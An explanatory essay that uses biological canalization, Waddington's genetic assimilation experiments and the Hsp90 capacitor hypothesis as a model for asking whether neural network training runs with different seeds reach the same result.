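# Canalization and Developmental Robustness as a Model for Reproducible Neural Network Training

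## What is canalization, and what would it mean for a training run?

Canalization is the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite differences in genes, environment and chance. The British biologist Conrad Hal Waddington introduced the term in 1942. He had observed that the reactions that build an animal produce one definite result even when conditions vary a little, and he credited natural selection with tuning them this way. Biologists now study canalization in fly wings, mouse skulls and inherited human disease. A similar question arises for artificial neural networks. Training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the data in random order, so another run with different random numbers might not produce the same model.

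Waddington had two kinds of observation in mind. One concerned tissues inside a single embryo. In a normal egg, Waddington (1956) wrote, a mass of tissue becomes a leg or a wing and rarely something intermediate, and development tends to return to its normal end after a mild disturbance. He pictured this as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, whose steep walls send the ball back to the valley floor after a small push. The other observation was that, among whole animals, the ordinary "wild type" of a species varies less in appearance than most mutants do. In their review *The Developmental-Genetics of Canalization*, Hallgrimsson, Green and colleagues (2019) treat this lower variation as the most general and convincing evidence that canalization exists, but they find it far from evident that the mechanisms keeping individuals alike are related to those that fix the fate of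 a tissue.

Comparing training runs is like comparing whole animals. In machine learning, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) uses the valleys as an analogy for how a network settles on one solution during training.

### What the word covers

An animal's genotype is its genetic makeup, and its phenotype is the resulting set of characteristics. Waddington argued in *The epigenotype* (1942) that a complex of developmental processes lies between the two. Following a 1997 paper by Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian, Hallgrimsson and colleagues define canalization as the suppression of phenotypic variation, whether that variation comes from genes or from the environment. The definition describes a disposition, so development can be canalized even when nothing has disturbed it.

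That matters because individuals can be alike for a dull reason, namely that nothing disturbed them. Green, Fish and colleagues (2017), in *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness*, put the distinction at the center of the definition: how often disturbing factors occur is one quantity, and how much effect each has on the phenotype is another. A line of algebra makes it plain. If a trait $y$ depends on some factor $x$ through a curve $y = f(x)$, then for small variations

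$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx f'(x)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x).$$

A small $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ means little disturbance, while a small slope $f'(x)$ means canalization. Green and colleagues' experiment used nine mouse genotypes with different levels of activity in *Fgf8*, a gene that helps shape the face. Hallgrimsson and colleagues report that mice could lose more than half of normal *Fgf8* activity with minimal change in facial shape. Below that level, the changes were large and grew steadily worse, and the spread in shape among mice rose and fell roughly as predicted from the slope of the curve.

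Measuring canalization therefore requires comparing two groups that face the same amount of genetic and environmental variation, with known influences such as age, sex and size under control. Uniformity within one group is not enough. Canalization is strictly a property of individuals, but it can't be measured in a single individual. Anyone claiming canalization has to specify a trait, a kind of perturbation and a comparison group.

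Whether a fly's eye is canalized depends on which feature of the eye is meant. *The Evolution of Variability and Robustness in Neural Development* (Hiesinger and Hassan, 2018) points out that the optical axes of the eye's facets and the wiring behind them are extremely precise, since the fly could not see properly otherwise. But the number of facets varies from fly to fly, and even the left and right eyes of one fly differ slightly in size.

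*The phenotypic variance gradient* describes the two standard tests of canalization. Researchers test environmental canalization by raising individuals of one genotype in different environments, and genetic canalization by raising different genotypes in the same environment. The comparison group can be another genotype. Hallgrimsson and colleagues cite a mouse study from their own laboratory that used 62 genotypes, each represented by genetically identical animals, and found that the spread within a genotype was partly heritable.

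Developmental stability is a concept close to canalization, but it concerns variation between replicated parts of one individual. It is usually measured by fluctuating asymmetry, the small random differences between structures that should match, such as left and right wings. Many biologists reserve the term developmental stability for resistance to random noise arising inside the organism, while *Associations Between Developmental Stability, Canalization, and Phenotypic Plasticity* also applies it to genetic and environmental disturbances. Biologists have long disputed whether canalization and developmental stability are fundamentally one process. *A Single Basis for Developmental Buffering of Drosophila Wing Shape* (Breuker, Patterson and Klingenberg, 2006) treats this as a question to investigate by measuring real organisms. Measurements have not settled the dispute. Hallgrimsson and colleagues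 found no significant relationship between the two in their own mice, other groups report varying degrees of association, and the review concludes that the mechanisms are at least partly distinct.

Plasticity is the tendency of the environment to influence the phenotype, and a trait can be both plastic and canalized. Hallgrimsson and colleagues call it an over-simplification to treat the two as opposites, as *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* does. Suppose that flies grow smaller wings when reared warm. The curve that relates temperature to average wing size is the reaction norm, and the whole range of sizes along it is plasticity. Canalization shows in how tightly the flies cluster around the curve at a given temperature. They can cluster tightly at moderate temperatures and loosely at stressful ones.

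The review also warns that canalization is a label for a pattern in data, not a mechanism, and this applies to neural networks too. Saying that canalization explains low variance only restates that the variance is low. Whether the low variance comes from dedicated molecules, such as the protein Hsp90, or from general features of development is a separate question.

### How a training run works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. Its designer chooses the architecture, which is the arrangement of units and connections, and then fills in initial weights at random. At that point the outputs are useless. Training improves them in small steps. Each step takes a batch, a small portion of the training data, and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The optimizer, the rule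 for changing weights, then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t; B_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the list of weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the current batch, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, or step size. The learning rate is one of the hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose beforehand and that training does not itself adjust. Batch size is another. Engineers save copies of the weights as they go, and each saved copy is a checkpoint.

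In this simple form, only the initial weights $\theta_0$ and the order of the batches $B_1, B_2, \ldots$ are random. Both are drawn from a pseudo-random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts the generator, so the same seed gives the same draws. The training recipe is everything that stays fixed between runs that differ only in seed (architecture, data, optimizer, hyperparameters).

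*Machine learning analysis of dimensional reduction conjecture for nonequilibrium Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless transition* (2023) gives an example from physics of how a change of seed can affect training. In the study, a network learned to sort inputs into two classes. Its loss began near 0.693, or $-\ln 0.5$, which is the loss from giving each class a probability of one half. Training then lowered the loss, but for the larger systems under study, some runs got stuck in a local minimum and never reached the low loss of the other runs. A local minimum is a set of weights from which every small step increases the loss. As a result of these stuck runs, accuracy varied from seed to seed.

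How often this happens depends on the training recipe. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) compared a standard layered network with a KAN, a newer design that learns the shapes of the functions along its connections. It used 468 seeds for the KAN and roughly 300 for the standard network (the paper gives both 280 and 334). The standard network performed about equally well whatever the seed, but some seeds left the KAN with very large errors on data held back from training. This comparison has what the biological definition requires, which is a trait (error on held-back data), a perturbation (the seed) and a second group that faced the same perturbation. The standard network is the more canalized of the two, at least on this problem.

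### Matching the two vocabularies

| Development | Training | Where the match is a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental noise | Seed | Researchers can reuse a seed; nobody can replay an embryo's accidents |
| Environment | Data | The order of the data could count as environment or as noise |
| Genotype | Training recipe | The recipe includes the data, which also stand for the environment |
| Phenotype | Trained structure or behavior | Someone has to pick which structure or behavior |

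The seed can be compared to developmental noise because training runs that share a recipe but differ in seed resemble clones. Genetically identical worms and grasshoppers differ in how their nerve cells connect, as Hiesinger and Hassan note, and the brains of identical human twins differ in structure, although nobody knows how much of the twins' difference comes from their surroundings. The comparison is imperfect because noise arises throughout an embryo's growth, whereas the initial weights are set before training starts. Canalization fits runs better than developmental stability, the term a strict biologist might prefer for resistance to internal noise, because developmental stability compares parts of one body, such as the left and right wings, and a network has no such parts. Separate runs are closer to separate animals of one genotype, and Hallgrimsson and colleagues count the variation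 among such animals as evidence about canalization.

Data resemble an environment because they come from outside and shape the result. Plasticity is desirable here, since a model trained on French text ought to produce French. Canalization against data is therefore desirable only where the variation ought not to matter, for instance when two training sets are different random samples from the same source. In the 1940s, the Russian biologist Ivan Schmalhausen similarly limited his version of canalization, "autonomization," to the suppression of non-adaptive variation around the reaction norm.

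Data order could count as either environment or developmental noise. *Canalization and developmental stability of the yellow-necked mouse (Apodemus flavicollis) mandible* gives the usual criterion, that environmental perturbations arise outside the individual and developmental noise arises within it, which would make batch order part of the environment. But a random shuffle carries no information about the task, and the same seed usually sets both the shuffle and the initial weights, as it did in the KAN experiment. A sensible convention is to count a random shuffle as noise and a deliberate ordering, such as easy examples before hard ones, as environment. Researchers can give each source of chance its own seed to find out which ones matter.

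The recipe corresponds to the genotype because every run shares it, as clones share a genotype, and because it affects how much the runs differ. Differences caused by the recipe need to be separated from differences caused by the seed. For example, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) measures how closely image-processing networks resemble recordings from the human visual cortex, using five seeds for each of several learning rules. In the early visual areas, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.001 to 0.006 on the similarity score. In V1, the first of those areas, untrained networks and networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method, differed by 0.031. That gap is too large to attribute to the seeds, so it reflects the recipe. If the seeds had differed by 0.03, comparing one untrained network with one trained network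 would have shown very little about the effect of the recipe.

This row is also the least clearly defined. The recipe includes the data, so in any experiment that varies the data, the "genotype" can include only the architecture, optimizer and hyperparameters. The learning rate could instead count as part of the environment, as rearing temperature does for a fly.

*Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) proposes treating a classifier's input-output behavior as its phenotype and its weights as its developing body. This is reasonable but narrow for our purposes. Biologists count bones and neural wiring as phenotype along with behavior, and a network's internal organization may vary or stay stable independently of its outputs.

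Psychiatry uses "canalization" in its own sense, which researchers have already adapted to neural networks. Carhart-Harris, Chandaria and colleagues (2023), in *Canalization and plasticity in psychopathology*, propose that mental illness develops as thoughts and habits become entrenched in response to adversity. Juliani, Safron and Kanai (2024), in *Deep CANALs*, apply this idea to machine learning and distinguish overfitting, in which a network responds poorly in unfamiliar contexts, from plasticity loss, in which its weights become hard to change when the task changes. Both papers concern how hard a single person or network becomes to change over time. This is separate from whether training runs agree, since ten networks could all resist change yet differ from one another, or agree closely yet remain easy to retrain.

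### Four levels at which runs can agree

Agreement in the weights is the strictest level, because two networks with the same architecture and identical weights agree in everything else too. But networks with different weights can still compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves the function exactly the same. Hiesinger and Hassan describe a biological parallel in which chance decides which of two sister cells takes fate A and which takes fate B, yet development reliably produces one of each.

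Runs can also be compared by internal structure, that is, by whether they contain the same circuits (groups of components that together carry out an identifiable computation), wherever in the network these lie. Sameness is hard to judge here. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a language model's internal organization forms during training, for four seeds. The paper examines one seed closely and reports differences in the others whose source could not be identified. It also acknowledges a tension between hoping for universal structure and wanting a method that can detect real differences between seeds. A method too coarse to detect them would make any set of runs look canalized.

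Outputs on familiar data, meaning new examples from the same source as the training data, are the easiest level to check and the one most papers report. Even here, average accuracy can mislead, because two classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time may make their mistakes on different examples and so disagree on as many as a fifth of all cases.

Two training runs can produce models that behave the same on familiar data but differently off-distribution, that is, on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Imagine a training set of photographs in which every wolf stands on snow and every dog on grass. One run may produce a network that responds to the animal, and another a network that responds to the background. Both score perfectly on further photographs of the same sort, and nothing in the training data favors one over the other, so which one a run produces may depend on the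 seed. The two networks would classify a photograph of a dog on snow differently. Biologists use the term cryptic variation for differences that are hidden under normal conditions and appear when conditions change. Waddington's best-known experiments revealed such variation by heating fly pupae.

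## How can a response to the environment become part of normal development?

Waddington heated the pupae to test an idea about evolution. Some traits appear only in animals that develop under unusual conditions. He argued that if selection favors such a trait for many generations, it may eventually appear under ordinary conditions too. He named this process genetic assimilation. It resembles the inheritance of acquired characters, the old theory that changes to a parent's body during its life pass to its offspring, but ordinary selection is enough to produce it.

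### Heat shock and missing crossveins

A fruit fly's wing has long veins joined by short crossveins. Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, started from a wild Edinburgh strain whose crossveins were always intact under normal rearing. He kept pupae at 40 °C for four hours, 17 to 23 hours after the pupal case formed. About 34 percent of the adults had a broken or missing posterior crossvein.

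He bred two lines from this stock. For the upward line he kept only flies that showed the defect after the shock, and for the downward line only flies that did not. He repeated the shock and the selection in every generation. From generation 5 he treated only pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, the most sensitive period, so the percentages from earlier generations are not strictly comparable with later ones.

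| Generation | Upward line: defect after shock | Downward line: defect after shock |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
| 10 | 71% | 24% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 21 | 97% | 27% |
| 23 | 97% | 14% |

Waddington could not explain the rebound in the downward line after generation 16.

In each generation he also reared some of the upward line without any shock. None of these flies had the defect until generation 14, when a few did, and by generation 16 the share was 1 to 2 percent. He then bred from these untreated flies and, with further selection, built four "high" lines in which 67 to 95 percent of flies showed the defect at 25 °C with no shock. The original strain and the downward line still showed none. The large percentages needed selection among unheated flies as well as heated ones, so the 1 to 2 percent is a fairer measure of what selection under the shock achieved by itself.

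The new trait was not especially well canalized. In one line with a high rate of the defect, 67 percent of flies had it at 25 °C and 99 percent at 18 °C. In a line that Waddington bred for normal wings from the same upward-selected stock, the share rose from 19 to 91 percent over the same drop in temperature. The defect also ranged from a small gap in a vein to a missing vein. Waddington theorized that selection would stabilize the new path of development as well as make it more common. The flies are good evidence that the trait no longer needed the shock, but much weaker evidence that its development had become insensitive to the environment.

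### Ether and the bithorax form

Waddington's 1956 experiment used a different stimulus and produced a more drastic change. A fly normally has one pair of wings and, on the next body segment, a pair of small balancing organs called halteres. When young embryos are exposed to ether vapor, some develop that segment as a partial copy of the one in front. In extreme cases, wings replace the halteres. These flies resemble those with mutations known as bithorax. Waddington again bred from the flies that responded, and after about 20 generations some flies developed the bithorax form without ether.

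Waddington (1957), in *The genetic basis of the ‘Assimilated Bithorax’ stock*, traced the inheritance of this trait partly to genes on all the chromosomes, which acted directly in the flies that carried them. The rest came from a recessive condition on the X chromosome that acted through the mother. Females with two copies had some bithorax offspring even when their other genes came from wild-type flies.

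### A threshold model

Suppose that each fly has a liability, a hidden tendency toward the trait that sums the small effects of many genes and of chance. Let liability $L$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the trait appear only when the total exceeds 3. In ordinary conditions almost no fly shows it:

$$P(L > 3) \approx 0.13\%.$$

Now suppose that a heat shock adds 2 to every fly's total. Any fly with a liability above 1 then shows the trait:

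$$P(L + 2 > 3) = P(L > 1) \approx 16\%.$$

The shock reveals which flies were already closest to the threshold, without changing their genes. A breeder would find one suitable parent among about 740 flies without the shock, and roughly one in six with it.

The chosen parents have an average liability of about 1.5. If a fifth of that advantage passes to their offspring, the population mean rises by 0.3 in the first generation. Later increases are smaller because more flies respond to the shock, so selecting the responders excludes fewer flies. On these assumptions, the mean takes about 14 generations to rise by 2. At that point, 16 percent of flies show the trait without a shock, and 84 percent show it with one.

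*Evolution of genetic assimilation* describes crossveinless flies in nearly the same way, except that heat lowers the threshold instead of adding to the total, which is mathematically equivalent.

Waddington's counts roughly fit the model. In generation 16, the trait appeared in 85 percent of heated flies and 1 to 2 percent of unheated ones, which implies that the heat shock shifts liability by about 3.2 standard deviations. In the starting population, where 34 percent of heated flies responded, a shift of that size implies that about one unheated fly in 7,000 would have shown the trait, so Waddington's seeing none is unsurprising. But the same calculation predicts the trait in 0.4 to 0.9 percent of unheated flies in generations 8 to 13, when he also saw none. The spread of liability or the effect of the shock probably changed over the generations.

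The model also shows why nothing acquired has to pass from parent to offspring. A breeder could heat half of each family, see which families responded most, and breed only from the unheated siblings in those families. The mean would still rise, and the trait would eventually appear without heat in flies that had no heated ancestors.

The physiologist Noble does not accept that description in *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics*. He agrees that selection probably brought together gene variants already present in the population, but he regards the result as the inheritance of an acquired character and would call Waddington a Lamarckian. He also supposes an early stage of "soft," epigenetic inheritance, in which the trait passes on before the genes have changed. The threshold model does not need this stage. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether "acquired" describes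 an individual or a population.

### Did the stress cause new mutations?

Heat or ether might instead have caused new mutations in the flies' DNA, which selection then picked out. This is plausible because stress can activate transposons, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to other places in the genome, sometimes disrupting a gene where they land.

Waddington thought new mutations were unlikely to explain the crossvein defect because so many genes contributed to it. His crosses showed a strong effect of the X chromosome. In one cross, about 40 percent of the sons that inherited an X from the high line had the defect, compared with 2 of 480 sons with a different X. This effect did not come only from the gene on the X already known to remove crossveins, and other chromosomes mattered too. Many new mutations would therefore have had to arise, and with thousands of flies in each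 generation, each mutation would have had to occur in many flies at once to become common so quickly.

He also argued that selection had worked immediately, which implies that the useful variation was there from the start. In his counts, however, the response in the upward line first fell from 34 to 23 percent and stayed there for three generations. Still, by generation 4 the response was 36 percent in the upward line and 18 percent in the downward line, which leaves little time for new mutations to accumulate.

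Inbred flies provide a better test because they have almost no genetic variation to select from. If the stress causes the mutations, selection should succeed in inbred flies too. Noble quotes Waddington's 1957 book, *The Strategy of the Genes*, as reporting that every attempt with inbred lines had failed. The test is strong but not decisive, because a particular inbred line might also lack active transposons.

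More direct evidence came in the 1990s, when geneticists repeated the ether selection on a genetically varied strain and tracked DNA differences in *Ultrabithorax*, a gene that helps determine the identity of the haltere segment. In eight generations, the share of flies that responded to ether rose from 13 to about 45 percent. One variant in the gene rose from 39 to 87 percent of chromosomes, and it fell to 11 percent in a line selected for resistance to ether. Variants in three other genes hardly changed in frequency. The treatment cannot have created the *Ultrabithorax* variant, because 39 percent of chromosomes already carried it at the start. However, the experiment measured only the response to ether, not whether the trait appeared without it.

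There is also good evidence that new mutations can drive the same phenomenon. According to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes, Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues found this when they repeated the heat-shock experiment with flies from natural populations and used modern sequencing. The mutations in their 2017 study included small deletions and transposon insertions. *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms* describes a related finding about Hsp90, a protein that many biologists credit with keeping existing variation hidden. Reducing it can also create new variation by causing transposons to move.

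Waddington wrote that the X-chromosome condition behind part of the bithorax result might have arisen by mutation during the selection or been present at very low frequency from the beginning. The condition also fits the threshold model badly, because anything that raises liability should make flies more responsive to ether, but offspring of mothers with the condition responded no more often than flies of similar genotype from other mothers. Selecting flies that responded to ether would therefore have done little to favor the condition.

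Existing variation explains the crossveinless flies better than new mutation does, but new mutation remains a plausible explanation for part of the bithorax result. Even if mutation played a large role, that would not mean that stress produces the changes an animal needs. Waddington pointed out that missing crossveins do not help a fly withstand heat. He chose the trait arbitrarily from several that the shock produced, and he expected that selecting another would have worked in much the same way.

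### When learning guides evolution

The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 that an animal's ability to adjust during its life can influence how its species evolves. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan modeled this idea, now called the Baldwin effect, in a small simulation.

Each simulated organism had 20 genes, and each gene controlled one possible connection in a simple network. A gene could fix its connection as present, fix it as absent, or leave it open to learning. Only one arrangement of the 20 connections was useful, and near matches earned no reward. With fixed genes alone, evolution would have to find that one combination among $2^{20}$, or about a million.

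The population had 1,000 organisms. On average, half of the genes were open, a quarter were fixed correctly and a quarter were fixed incorrectly. Each organism had 1,000 learning trials, and on each trial it guessed the settings of its open connections at random. If it hit the correct arrangement, it stopped guessing. Its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

$$1 + \frac{19n}{1000},$$

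where $n$ is the number of trials left when it succeeded. Failure gave a value of 1, and early success a value close to 20. Offspring inherited a mixture of two parents' original genes, including the open ones, and nothing that either parent had guessed.

An organism with even one wrongly fixed gene could never succeed. Given the starting proportions, only about three in 1,000 organisms had no wrongly fixed genes. Among those, each additional correctly fixed gene halved the number of combinations to search, so success tended to come sooner and bring more offspring. Learning had turned an isolated fitness peak into a slope, so selection could favor organisms with only some of the correct genes fixed. Wrongly fixed genes soon almost vanished and correctly fixed ones spread. Many genes stayed open, though, because an organism with only a few left to guess found the correct combination so quickly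 that fixing them brought little further advantage.

The Baldwin effect overlaps with genetic assimilation, and writers do not always separate the terms. In genetic assimilation, a trait that first needed an environmental stimulus later appears without it, so the trait becomes less plastic. The Baldwin effect is broader. Learning or other adjustment affects which individuals survive and reproduce, and selection may then favor inborn solutions or better learners. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the fixing of correct genes resembles assimilation, while the genes left open to learning preserved plasticity. Waddington's flies did not learn, and their response to heat gave them no advantage until he bred only from the flies that showed it.

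### Evolving the starting weights of a network

A recent preprint applies the same logic to networks that learn by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights described in the previous section. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, treated a network's initial weights as its inherited material. In every generation they trained each network briefly, measured its performance after that training, and chose parents from the best three. Each child then received a slightly altered copy of its parent's weights from before training:

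$$\theta_0^{\text{child}} = \theta_0^{\text{parent}} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Learning affected which networks reproduced, but no learned weights passed to the next generation.

One task was to link items such as "canary" to attributes such as "can fly." Over 4,000 generations of this procedure, the networks' loss stayed flat or got worse. Yet when Midler and Vazquez trained the evolved networks further, the networks reached the target in 148 passes through the data, compared with an average of 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. Ordinary networks separated broad categories such as plants and animals before finer ones such as birds and fish, while the most evolved networks kept all the levels apart throughout training. The second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. Evolved networks balanced it for about 5 of a possible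 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained ones, but their choices of direction overlapped with those of successful networks more than chance would predict.

The standard deviation of training time also fell, from 159 passes to zero. This may not reflect canalization, because repeated training from one saved set of weights, with nothing random in the procedure, would give zero spread anyway. Evolving several populations separately and comparing the trained results would be a better test.

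The journal *eLife*'s assessment of the preprint called the evidence incomplete. One reviewer asked for a control in which networks get a little training, then some noise, then more training, with no selection, because it was unclear how much selection contributed to the results. The other judged the algorithm to be a rediscovery, since it closely resembles MAML, a 2017 method that uses gradient descent to find initial weights from which a network learns quickly. A 2020 version of MAML had already used an evolutionary search to find those weights. This reviewer also noted that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms inherited starting conditions rather than learned results, contrary to the preprint's account of earlier work.

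The same reviewer suggested that learning may have been faster because evolution pushed the network's internal responses to all the items apart, which would make the items easy to distinguish without capturing how they are related. The results also depended heavily on the settings. Each generation allowed 100 passes of training, fewer than the 148 that the final networks needed, so with a larger allowance the networks might not have evolved for 4,000 generations without improving.

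### What assimilation would require in training

A neural network counterpart of Waddington's experiment would need an outer process that selects among initial weights or training recipes. Suppose that networks solve a type of problem only when their training data include hints. A researcher could train many networks with hints, make slightly altered copies of the initial weights that led to the best results, and repeat. To test for assimilation, the researcher would train the final generation without hints. If its networks solved the problems and networks from the original population did not, the response to hints would have been assimilated.

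Starting a network's training from another network's trained weights, as engineers routinely do, would not count as genetic assimilation. The new network would directly inherit what its predecessor learned, and Waddington's flies did not need that kind of inheritance.

Engineers perform a form of outer selection when they try several recipes and keep the one that scores best. This favors whatever the score measures, so if they compare recipes by the best result of a few runs, a recipe with widely scattered results can win because it occasionally produces a very good one. To select for canalization, they would train networks with each recipe using several seeds and penalize differences among the results.

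A single training run involves no such selection, because there is only one recipe, there are no offspring, and gradient descent changes the one set of weights directly. A model that solves problems with hints early in the run and without them later has simply learned to do so.

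## How does Hsp90 buffer development, and what does disabling it prove?

Waddington's flies carried many gene variants that made no visible difference until heat or ether exposed them. In 1998 the biologists Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist proposed that a single protein, Hsp90, keeps much of such variation hidden. When they impaired it in fruit flies, deformed eyes, legs and wings appeared, and many biologists took the result as evidence that Hsp90 canalizes development. Later experiments confirmed that impairing Hsp90 exposes hidden variation. This does not prove that a working Hsp90 makes an organism less sensitive to mutation, and a direct test in yeast suggests that it does not.

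### What Hsp90 does

A protein is a long chain that has to fold into the right shape before it can work. Chaperones are proteins that help other proteins fold and stop them from clumping together. Hsp90 (heat shock protein 90) is an especially abundant chaperone. Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla (2007), in *The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution*, report that it makes up as much as 1 or 2 percent of a cell's soluble protein even when the cell is not under stress.

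Most proteins fold without Hsp90. Under normal conditions, it mainly helps "client" proteins, many of which relay signals that control when a cell divides or what type of cell it becomes. Hsp90 and its partner proteins bind to an immature client and keep it ready for activation. Once the client meets the molecule that activates it, the client takes its final form and generally no longer needs Hsp90.

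Heat damages proteins throughout the cell, and Hsp90 binds to these as well as to its clients. The cell makes more Hsp90 in response, but severe stress may still leave too little for the clients. A mutation that disables one of a fly's two copies of the Hsp90 gene also causes a shortage. Flies with this mutation usually survive and reproduce, but many of the Hsp90 clients in their cells work poorly.

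A shortage of Hsp90 could expose hidden gene variants directly or indirectly. A variant may make a client slightly unstable, so that it folds properly only when Hsp90 is plentiful. Or it may affect a different protein in the same signaling pathway, weakening the signal slightly, which does no harm until the clients start to fail. Rutherford and colleagues think the indirect route is common, because their work suggests that much of the hidden variation lies in proteins that are not clients.

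Either way, the threshold model from the previous section applies, with signal strength as the liability. Rutherford and colleagues estimate from counts of fly bristles that halving Hsp90 weakens the signal by more than two standard deviations. In flies whose pathways were already weak, the signal then falls below the level that normal development requires.

### Flies, plants and fish

Rutherford and Lindquist found abnormalities in flies that had a defective copy of the Hsp90 gene or had received an Hsp90-blocking drug during development. The abnormalities ran in families, and which ones appeared depended on the strain, so a fly's particular deformity depended on its other genes as well as the shortage of Hsp90.

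In one selection experiment, Rutherford and Lindquist mated a single male that had deformed eyes with related normal females, then bred from his deformed descendants. In the fourth generation they split the stock into three lines selected for the deformity and three selected against it. By generation 15, about 80 to 90 percent of flies in the lines selected for the deformity had it, compared with almost none in the others. The original Hsp90 mutation had by then disappeared from all the lines, because flies that carried it reproduced less well. The deformity no longer depended on a shortage of Hsp90, just as Waddington's crossvein defect no longer depended on heat.

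In 2002, Queitsch, Sangster and Lindquist reported similar results in thale cress, a small plant common in genetics laboratories. Low doses of Hsp90-blocking drugs produced abnormal seedlings, and the abnormalities again depended on the strain. But *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* (Geiler-Samerotte, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) notes that some inbred plant lines showed their characteristic abnormalities even without the drug, though less often and more mildly. The drug may therefore have made genetically identical plants more variable rather than exposing new differences between lines.

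The dose mattered in the zebrafish experiments. Earlier researchers had used enough of a drug to deform 80 percent of embryos of every strain, which shows that fish need Hsp90 but reveals little about hidden variants. *Hsp90 Selectively Modulates Phenotype in Vertebrate Development* (Yeyati, Bancewicz and colleagues, 2007) used weaker treatments, starting about five hours after fertilization. At that strength and timing, the treatments did not significantly impair ordinary strains, but in another strain they produced missing or very small eyes, which nobody had seen in that strain before. Inbreeding the offspring of unaffected carriers made these defects much more common, so the fish must already have carried variants for them.

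Yeyati and colleagues also reduced Hsp90 in fish with known eye mutations. In the *sunrise* mutant, the lens became smaller and more misshapen, and coloboma, a gap in the eye, became three times as common. In the *dreumes* mutant, the lens became rounder and closer to normal. Both mutations change a single amino acid in a protein. Two mutants whose genes contain a premature stop signal did not respond, which makes sense if Hsp90 can stabilize a slightly faulty protein but cannot complete a truncated one.

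### Small eyes in flour beetles

Critics of the capacitor idea argued that this kind of variation could hardly help a species adapt, because most of the exposed traits are deformities. The deformed-eye flies were an ambiguous case, because after about 40 generations researchers could detect no harm to their survival or fertility but found no benefit either.

In *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*, Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) report a trait that does bring a benefit under some conditions. They injected male pupae of the red flour beetle with RNA that silences an Hsp90 gene. Among 757 of the males' grandchildren, 32 had unusually small eyes, all from two of 15 breeding pairs. In separate experiments, feeding larvae an Hsp90-blocking drug led to the same trait. The trait persisted for generations in beetles with normal Hsp90 activity. Crosses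 between small-eyed beetles from the RNA and drug experiments produced only small-eyed offspring, so both groups carried variants at the same place in the genome.

The team then compared the DNA of small-eyed and normal beetles and found one region that differed strongly between them. It contained *atonal*, a gene that eyes need to form light-sensing cells. When the team silenced *atonal* in normal larvae, 41 to 74 percent of the adults had small eyes, depending on the experiment. The gene's protein-coding sequence did not explain the trait, so Sayed and colleagues suspect a variant in nearby DNA that controls when and where *atonal* is active. Roughly halving the activity of the Hsp90 gene in larvae also reduced *atonal* activity by about 70 percent.

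Under constant light, small-eyed pairs produced an average of 24.3 offspring and their normal-eyed siblings 18.3. Under an ordinary cycle of light and dark, the averages were 21.0 and 20.4, not a significant difference. So a variant that appeared after an Hsp90 shortage can be useful in the right environment.

Whether Hsp90 had been hiding the variant is less clear. The trait is recessive, so a beetle with one copy of the variant usually has normal eyes regardless of Hsp90 activity. About 25 percent of the offspring of two such carriers should have small eyes. The two affected families had 25.5 and 29.4 percent, and Hsp90 activity in the descendants of the treated males was normal. A chance pairing of carriers would give the same result. However, the trait had never appeared in this stock before, and it appeared in repeated experiments. Sayed and colleagues think that heritable changes in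 how cells package their DNA also contribute, partly because drugs that alter this packaging led some small-eyed beetles to have normal-eyed offspring. The recurrence at one place in the genome makes newly inserted transposons an unlikely cause.

### Why exposed variation does not prove lost robustness

The main objection to calling Hsp90 an agent of canalization is consistent with all these observations. A failed buffer will expose hidden variation, but such variation can also appear when nothing has become less robust. Any large change to an organism alters the effects of many gene variants, increasing some and reducing others. Natural selection has already removed many of the variants with large effects under normal conditions, so those that remain are disproportionately ones whose effects grow when conditions change.

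A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that every strain in a population carries one mutation. Let $a$ be the mutation's effect on some trait when Hsp90 works, and $b$ its effect when Hsp90 is impaired. Let both follow normal distributions with mean 0, independently of each other, with

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(b) = 0.5.$$

Among new mutations, impairing Hsp90 halves the variance. On these assumptions, organisms are more robust to mutation *without* it. Now let selection remove every strain in which $a$ is above 1 or below −1. Selection cannot act on $b$, since Hsp90 normally works. Among the surviving strains,

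$$\mathrm{Var}(a) \approx 0.29, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(b) = 0.5.$$

Impairing Hsp90 now raises the variance by about 70 percent. A biologist who studied only the survivors would conclude that Hsp90 is a buffer, although it amplifies the effects of mutations in general.

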